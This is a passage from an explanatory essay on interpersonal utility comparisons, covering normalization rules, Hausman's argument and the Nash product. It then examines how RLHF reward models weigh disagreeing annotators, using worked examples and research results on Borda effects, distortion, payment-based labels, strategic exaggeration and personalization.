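The zero-one rule picks B, but the variance rule picks A. The standard deviations are 0.421 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob, so dividing by them increases Ann's numbers more than Bob's. Removing D, which neither of them favours, changes the standard deviations to 0.450 for Ann and 0.471 for Bob, and the variance rule then picks B.

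The zero-one rule is also sensitive to options nobody wants. If we add an option E to the original four, with a utility of 0 for Ann and −1 for Bob, the bottom of Bob's scale moves down to E. This puts A and D at 0.5 for him and leaves B and C at 1. A then beats B by 1.5 to 1.1.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, suggest avoiding such reversals by setting each person's scale once, using all the options that might ever come up, weighted by how likely they were to come up in the first place. Removing D from today's choice then changes nobody's scale. This also allows a decision to matter a lot to one person and hardly at all to another, which is impossible if we rescale everyone for each decision. They admit this method is much harder to use, since we rarely know where an option falls among everything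 that could be on offer.

### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer the variance rule because they think it gives everyone equal say. Their argument is mainly about how someone unsure which moral theory is true can give each theory its due influence, but they think it is also relevant to comparisons between people.

A person who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the total. The further someone's utilities are from all being equal, the more influence they have. We can treat Ann's four utilities as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space and measure its distance to the nearest point where all four are equal. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of her utilities, so giving everyone the same distance means giving everyone the same variance.

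This depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If we use the gap between the best and worst options instead, the same argument supports the zero-one rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a second argument, based on the idea of voting power. They consider how much better the expected outcome would be, by each theory's own standards, if that theory received slightly more weight. Only the variance rule makes this gain equal for all theories.

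They also object that the zero-one rule favours anyone who sorts the options into two groups. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying. Under the zero-one rule, any lie is as bad on the ban as those ten billion lives are on utilitarianism, so Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. The variance rule helps Ann because she has one option that stands out, while Bob has a mild version of the two-group pattern, with two options at 1 and two at 0.

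But giving people equal say doesn't mean that the numbers measure how much each person gains. Suppose A is a cure for Ann's chronic pain, while B and C would paint Bob's office in colours he likes. Their utilities could be the same as those in the table, and both rules would then treat Bob's paint as comparable in importance to Ann's cure. Equal say may still be a fair way to settle a dispute between people who each deserve a vote, and it prevents someone with extremely strong preferences from dominating every decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether normalization is a way to discover real comparisons or a replacement for them.

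### Counting noticeable differences

Another rule compares people's utility using the smallest change each person can notice. If each of ten cups contains slightly more sugar than the one before, someone may be unable to tell any cup from the next and yet clearly prefer the first to the tenth. Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that these just-noticeable differences could serve as a common unit. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that the unit can be found from consumer choices alone. An earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), weights each person by the inverse of their just-noticeable difference.

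If the smallest change Ann notices is 0.1 on her scale and the smallest Bob notices is 0.2 on his, A is worth 10 steps and B is worth 1 + 5 = 6. With the thresholds swapped, A is worth 5 and B is worth 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Unlike the other two rules, this one uses a further fact about each person, but it is less clear that this fact is relevant. A person can notice many differences without caring much about any of them, like the discerning voter who saw 98 candidates between two others.

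In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng instead counts just-perceivable increments of happiness and, with a further assumption about majority preferences, derives an unweighted sum. Happiness is more plausibly what a utilitarian wants to add up, but the rule then depends on the assumption that the smallest perceivable increment is worth the same to everyone.

### Hausman's argument against preferences

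The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that anyone who takes welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences has to use the zero-one rule. On that view, utility shows only how far up their own ranking a person is. At the bottom, none of a person's preferences are satisfied, and at the top all of them are. To say that Ann's bottom is lower than Bob's is to bring in something other than preference satisfaction. So the two bottoms must be equal, and the two tops as well. (If someone's utilities have no upper or lower limit, Hausman thought no comparison was possible.)

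This argument does not rely on fairness, and Hausman thought the rule was unfair. The scale has to cover everything a person can conceive of, so people who are good at imagining bliss are rated worse off than people who aren't, even if their lives are the same. He took this as a reason to reject the theory. Weintraub (1996) sets out the reasoning in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*: preferences can be compared only by the zero-one rule, the rule is unfair, and a view of welfare that can't support acceptable comparisons is untenable.

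Weintraub contends that Hausman's arguments for the first premise fail, and that the third premise, if correct, could be used against other plausible views of what is good for people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject the first premise, because other normalizations exist. Hausman could reply that they exist as formulas but don't measure how fully preferences are satisfied. A better way to resist him may be to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact, separate from its place in a ranking, an option Greaves and Lederman mention at the end of their paper. Ann at her worst could then be worse off than Bob at his because she wants more strongly to escape. But we would still need a way to find out how strong her desire is.

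### A unit outside anyone's preferences

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, published in August, look for a unit in the world outside people's preferences. They call utilities comparable if a single unit, defined without reference to anyone's preferences, fits them all. Their simplest example is a good that everyone values linearly, so that person *s* has utility

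*u*ₛ = *x*₁ + *v*ₛ(*x*₂),

where *x*₁ is the amount of that good and *x*₂ the amount of another. Adding *t* units of the first good raises everyone's utility by exactly *t*, however much they already have. If the good is money, and Anna would pay £3 to swap the film for the concert while Ben would pay £5, the ticket is worth 3 to Anna and 5 to Ben.

By this measure, a pound is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, and moving money between them never changes the total. Robbins would have pointed out that this follows from the choice of unit and is not evidence about their satisfaction. Caradonna and Raines would agree, since they make no claim about what people feel and argue only that a planner can consistently treat such numbers as measured in one unit. Some groups have no common unit, for instance when no change would please everybody. Others have several, which can lead to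 different decisions, and choosing between them takes further economic or moral reasons.

The unit can also be a shift of probability instead of a physical good. Caradonna and Raines consider lotteries over sums of money, where everyone prefers more to less and so agrees on the best and worst prizes. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from one prize to another, and everyone welcomes that shift, adding up the comparable utilities gives Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the prizes. If the shift is from the worst prize to the best, everyone's utilities must have the same range, and the result is the sum of utilities normalized by the zero-one rule.

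A third unit multiplies the chance of every prize except the worst by the same factor. If the factor is 1.1, everyone's expected utility, measured from the worst prize, rises by 10%, so its logarithm rises by the same amount for each person. Adding the logarithms ranks lotteries the same way as multiplying the utilities, a rule called the Nash product. Caradonna and Raines prove that when people's preferences are varied enough, the only other possible rules are mixtures of these.

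The Nash product avoids having to choose a unit for each person's utility. With the utilities in the table, B scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the other options score 0. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten multiplies every score by ten, so B still wins. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, proves the same for rules that assign people to places or goods. In effect, the Nash product compares proportional gains, so doubling Ann's utility counts as much as doubling Bob's.

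But doubling is meaningful only if we know where zero is. Suppose we move Bob's zero down by one unit, to a worse fallback, so his utilities become 1, 2, 2 and 1. A now scores 1 × 1 = 1 and B scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so A wins. Caradonna and Raines can use the worst prize as the zero because everyone agrees which prize that is. Aldridge uses the utility each person could expect from a random assignment, and gives a score of zero to any outcome that leaves someone below that level. For Ann and Bob, those levels are 0.275 and 0.5, and none of the four options leaves both of them above their levels. A lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B would, since it gives Ann 0.4 and Bob 0.67. Which fallback is appropriate depends on what each person is entitled to if they don't reach an agreement, and their preferences don't determine that.

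## How do AI systems trained on many people's preferences weigh them?

Developers of AI chatbots have to aggregate preferences whenever they train one system on the judgements of many people. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring responses. If people disagree, the score has to favour some of them over others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how it does this.

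### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another rises with the difference in their utilities. If responses *x* and *y* have scores *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*), the chance that someone chooses *x* is

σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

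This works well if everyone has the same utilities and sometimes chooses by mistake. But if 60% of people choose *x* over *y*, everyone may slightly prefer *x*, or 60% may firmly prefer *x* and 40% firmly prefer *y*. Training produces the same scores in both cases.

Halpern and colleagues describe an idealized case with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. The fitted scores then rank responses by Borda score, the share of its comparisons that a response wins. Raising a response's score slightly makes the model predict more wins for it, which improves the fit if the predicted share of wins was too low and worsens it if the share was too high. At the best fit, the predicted and actual shares are therefore equal. When two responses face the same mix of opponents, the one with the higher score has the higher predicted share, and therefore the higher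 actual share.

This is in effect the points method that Arrow criticised, and the ranking of two responses again depends on what else is available. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user:

| Response | Utility for type A | Utility for type B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
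| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose developers sample responses 1 and 2 equally often for comparison. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sample, response 2 ranks first. If response 3 makes up 4%, response 1 ranks first, because it beats response 3 more often (57% of the time) than response 2 does (52%). Collecting more data doesn't prevent this. Halpern and colleagues point out that chatbots often generate many near-copies of one answer, which can shift other answers' scores in a similar way.

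Shirali and colleagues also show how the Borda score can favour a compromise. In their example, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score.

Actual reward models also have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they can't adjust each score separately. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that this can break even the Pareto principle, because a model can score response A below response B when every voter prefers A. The proof covers polynomial scoring formulas of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. Roughly, a model may fit the data better overall by getting one unanimous comparison wrong if that helps it fit the many disputed ones.

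### The comparison hidden in the noise

To allow for people who really do differ, researchers give each person their own utilities *u* and write the chance of choosing *x* over *y* as

σ(*b*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))).

The number *b* measures how consistently the person chooses the option they prefer. At *b* = 0 they choose at random, and when *b* is very large they almost always choose their preferred option.

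If we double someone's utilities and halve their *b*, the formula gives the same probabilities. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same equivalence for simulated labellers. Making them twice as noisy is like halving every difference in quality, so their accuracy on a pair they used to label correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. Choices therefore reveal only the product of *b* and a utility difference, so, as with Anna and Ben, they don't determine the unit of each person's utility.

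The usual solution is to assume that everyone has the same *b*. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the equivalent assumption that the errors in different annotators' evaluations all have the same spread. This assumption implies that two people who choose equally consistently gain equally from getting what they prefer. That is a difference comparison between people, similar to Edgeworth's proposal to count just-noticeable differences. But people may also choose consistently because they are paying attention, know the subject well or can easily see the difference.

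Suppose 60% of users prefer response *y* to response *z* by 0.1, and 40% prefer *z* by 0.9. On average *z* is better by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Which response wins more comparisons depends on *b*:

| Shared *b* | Majority chooses *y* | Minority chooses *y* | *y* wins overall | Ranked first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20 | 88.1% | almost never | 52.8% | *y* |
| 5 | 62.2% | 1.1% | 37.8% | *z* |

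The reward model ranks the better response higher when people choose less consistently. At *b* = 20, someone with a preference of 0.3 chooses the response they prefer more than 99% of the time. A preference of 0.9 can hardly raise that rate, so the result is close to a headcount. At *b* = 5, the majority often choose *z* because they only weakly prefer the other response.

The average depends on the assumption that all users have the same *b*. Users would make the same choices between the two responses if the majority had *b* = 2.5 instead of 20 and preferred *y* by 0.8. In that case, *y* would be better on average, by 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.12.

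*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that estimate a separate *b* for each annotator. Separate estimates make sense if annotators have the same utilities and differ only in reliability. If their utilities differ too, we still can't tell a noisy person with strong preferences from a consistent person with weak ones.

Even with a shared *b*, standard training gives people unequal weight. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses a case in which utilities depend linearly on features of the responses and the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. Each person's weight is then the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their chance of choosing the first response in a pair, so people with stronger preferences get less weight. A pair contributes 0.25 to this average if the person is equally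 likely to choose either response, but only about 0.01 if they are 99% likely to choose one of them.

Aouad and colleagues propose a training method that considers only whether the scores put each pair in the right order, not the size of the gap. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations of users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the simulations didn't impose symmetry. But in the example with *y* and *z*, utilities aren't spread symmetrically, and at *b* = 20 this method would still put *y* first.

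### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the outcome can get. They assume that everyone has the same *b* and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method delivers. If each user gives only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

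(*b*/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵇ)/(1 − e⁻ᵇ).

This is about 2.5 at *b* = 5 and 10 at *b* = 20.

Their proof uses a population like this one. At *b* = 20, suppose about 9% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 91% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. Across the population, each response in any pair is then chosen half the time, so even unlimited comparisons can't reveal which response is special. Its average utility is about 0.091, ten times the 0.009 of the others, but a method that has to guess among many responses will almost always miss it. This happens because σ flattens as the utility gap grows. Near a tie, a gap of 0.01 shifts the probability of a choice by about 5 percentage points, but a gap of 1 shifts it by only 50 points, or 0.5 points per 0.01.

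Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion from standard training is at most the square of the unavoidable minimum, and at least about *b* when *b* is large. These limits apply if training can change the chatbot's behaviour freely. In practice, developers penalise the chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with *b*.

To show this, Gölz and colleagues use a case in which most comparisons involve a popular response that the original chatbot almost never gives. The scores of two other responses depend mainly on how often they beat the popular one. If a tiny group loves one of these two, it can win a few more comparisons and get a higher score than the other, even though the other has a much higher average utility. The chatbot can't move far enough from its original behaviour to give the popular response, so it shifts towards the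 response with the lower average utility of the other two.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of responses that people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted mixture. It does this without giving responses scores. With Arrow's three voters, whose majority preferences form a cycle over disarmament, cold war and hot war, it chooses each option a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, even when the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour, so its worst case is better than that of standard training. But when *y* and *z* are the only options and there is no limit on how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour, Nash learning always picks the majority's choice, so at *b* = 20 it also picks *y*.

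Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 is itself an assumption about how people compare. Together with the shared *b*, it means that nobody can have more than a certain amount at stake. Aouad and colleagues show that without this limit, the loss from standard training can grow indefinitely. If 70% of users prefer one option by 1 and 30% prefer the other by a much larger amount, standard training produces a model that favors the first option, however large that amount becomes.

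A ratio of averages also requires a meaningful zero. If utilities in the earlier example ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, every choice would stay the same, but the averages would be 1.091 and 1.009, and their ratio would be only 1.08.

### Asking people what they would pay

A more direct approach is to ask people how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method using only choices between responses can always find the best chatbot. Suppose one chatbot gives better medical advice and another writes with more style. Two developers could agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. They would record identical choices, so any such method would select the same chatbot for both, and it would be the wrong choice for one of them.

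The Bradley–Terry model can't reliably recover how strongly people prefer a response from how often they choose it. Nearly everyone will pick a response without an obvious spelling mistake over an otherwise identical one with the mistake, and nearly everyone will pick sound medical advice over dangerous advice, even though the choice of medical advice matters much more.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer per item than just choosing between the responses. The researchers then trained one chatbot on the amounts and another on the choices alone, using a common method that skips the separate reward model. On new examples, the first chatbot's squared error in predicting what labellers would pay was 55.92% lower. The test favoured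 the first chatbot because it had been trained on amounts, but the result shows that the amounts aren't just noise.

The benchmark results are mixed but mostly favourable:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
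| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.80% | 5.9% |

The chatbot trained on amounts did better where people said more was at stake and worse on style, a tradeoff the researchers wanted.

Whitfill and Slocum say they are modelling a single developer's preferences, not aggregating different people's. Cardinal utility for one person is enough for that. If we use the same data to represent many users, we have to decide how one person's dollar compares with another's. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is always worth the same to a given person, but this doesn't imply that it is worth the same to everyone. If a rich labeller offers $10 for a correction and a poor one offers $1, they may care about it equally, but adding up the dollars would give the rich labeller ten times the weight. Robbins raised this problem about rich and poor people, and here it affects the training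 data.

The researchers also divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, as in variance normalization. If one labeller offers $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements and another offers $10, $20 and $30, their amounts are identical after the division. This removes the effect of wealth. But if both labellers have the same income and the second offers more because they depend on the chatbot for medical advice, it removes a real difference in what they stand to gain.

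### Asking the same person again

Developers can also learn how strong people's preferences are from their choices, if they ask each person more than once and track who gave each answer. Halpern and colleagues compare a population in which everyone is indifferent with one split evenly into two opposed camps. One comparison per person gives a 50–50 result in both. If we ask everyone the same question twice, indifferent people change their answer about half the time, while people with strong preferences rarely do. Under certain conditions on how utilities vary, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and having each person choose the best of three responses can also work.

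Collecting several comparisons from each user can help only if the training method takes into account which ones came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to Nash learning and standard training when users give several comparisons, because both methods pool the comparisons without tracking who gave them.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how much repetition is necessary. If someone chooses *y* with probability *p*, the utility difference is log(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*b*. For the majority at *b* = 20, this is log(0.88/0.12)/20, or about 0.1. A few answers give only a rough estimate of *p*, and the resulting errors don't cancel out when we average over people. One method Aiyer and Shao propose would give these users an average estimate of 0.057 after two answers each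 and 0.094 after ten.

They prove that the number of repetitions per person must grow with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options, and that growth at this rate is enough. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of questions per person. With a randomized method, the average number per person doesn't grow as the gap shrinks, although a few people still have to answer many times.

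These results treat *b* as fixed and known, and the number of questions needed can depend heavily on it. In the earlier example, a minority user at *b* = 5 would choose *y* about once in 91 comparisons, so we could estimate the strength of their preference by asking many questions. At *b* = 20, they would do so about once in 66 million. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, whereas the theory assumes independent answers. Current data fall far short of what the method needs. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. However many answers people give, we can still infer only the product of *b* and a utility difference.

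### When people exaggerate

Someone who knows that stronger preferences count for more has a reason to overstate theirs. If *y* and *z* were compared by reported strength, the majority could claim to prefer *y* by 1 instead of 0.1. Its total would rise from 0.06 to 0.6, above the minority's 0.36. If the minority also claimed the maximum, the totals would be 0.6 and 0.4, which reflect only how many people prefer each option.

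*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a training method that multiplies the penalty for getting a comparison wrong by the strength the annotator reported, so a preference of strength 3 counts three times as much as one of strength 1. The paper justifies this on the grounds that annotators make fewer mistakes when one response is much better. The weighting makes sense if annotators are all trying to judge the same thing. It makes less sense if they want different things and know how the developer will use their answers, because they can exaggerate to gain influence. Asking people how much they would pay for something has the same weakness when nobody has to pay.

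Some methods designed for diverse preferences are vulnerable to dishonest labellers even when people only choose between options. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, for one such method, a single dishonest labeller can in the worst case destroy almost all the achievable welfare.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that counting only which side each person takes can remove the incentive to exaggerate. One such rule picks a person at random for each question and follows their choice. Nobody gains by lying, but a large group with weak preferences can impose heavy losses on a small group with strong ones, and the worst-case loss has no limit.

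Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that standard training has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as answering each question as a randomly chosen labeller would. The proof assumes that utilities are linear in the features the model uses and that the chatbot faces the same questions in use as in training. Whoever recruits the labellers therefore decides how much each kind of person counts, usually without stating any weights.

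### A separate model for each person

Personalization avoids much of the need to weigh people's preferences against each other. If Anna likes short answers and Ben likes long ones, a chatbot can give each what they want without comparing their gains. Training a separate model for every user would take too much data, so developers typically train a few components that all users share and learn each person's mix of them from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that such systems may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

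Personalization can't settle decisions that affect everyone. For example, if a hospital uses an AI system to help allocate kidneys, models personalized to two patients' families may disagree about who should get a kidney, but only one patient can receive it. Even if the hospital learned each person's preferences perfectly, it would still have to combine them.

One proposal is to train a reward model for each group and then maximize the score of the worst-off group. Like maximin, this requires levels that can be compared between groups, which scores fitted to choices don't provide. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model whose scores are always the lowest can control the result alone. Developers therefore rescale the scores first, for example by subtracting each model's minimum or by using its mean and standard deviation. The choice of rescaling helps determine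 which group counts as worst off.

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a guarantee that avoids this difficulty. Each person must do at least as well as if the system had chosen at random, which we can check on that person's own scale. In data on chatbot responses from 2,387 annotators, some people fell below that level under standard training, under the random-person rule and even when the system maximized total utility. Enforcing the guarantee protected them but lowered average utility. Many policies can satisfy the guarantee, however, and Wojtowicz and colleagues choose among them by maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, which again requires comparable units.
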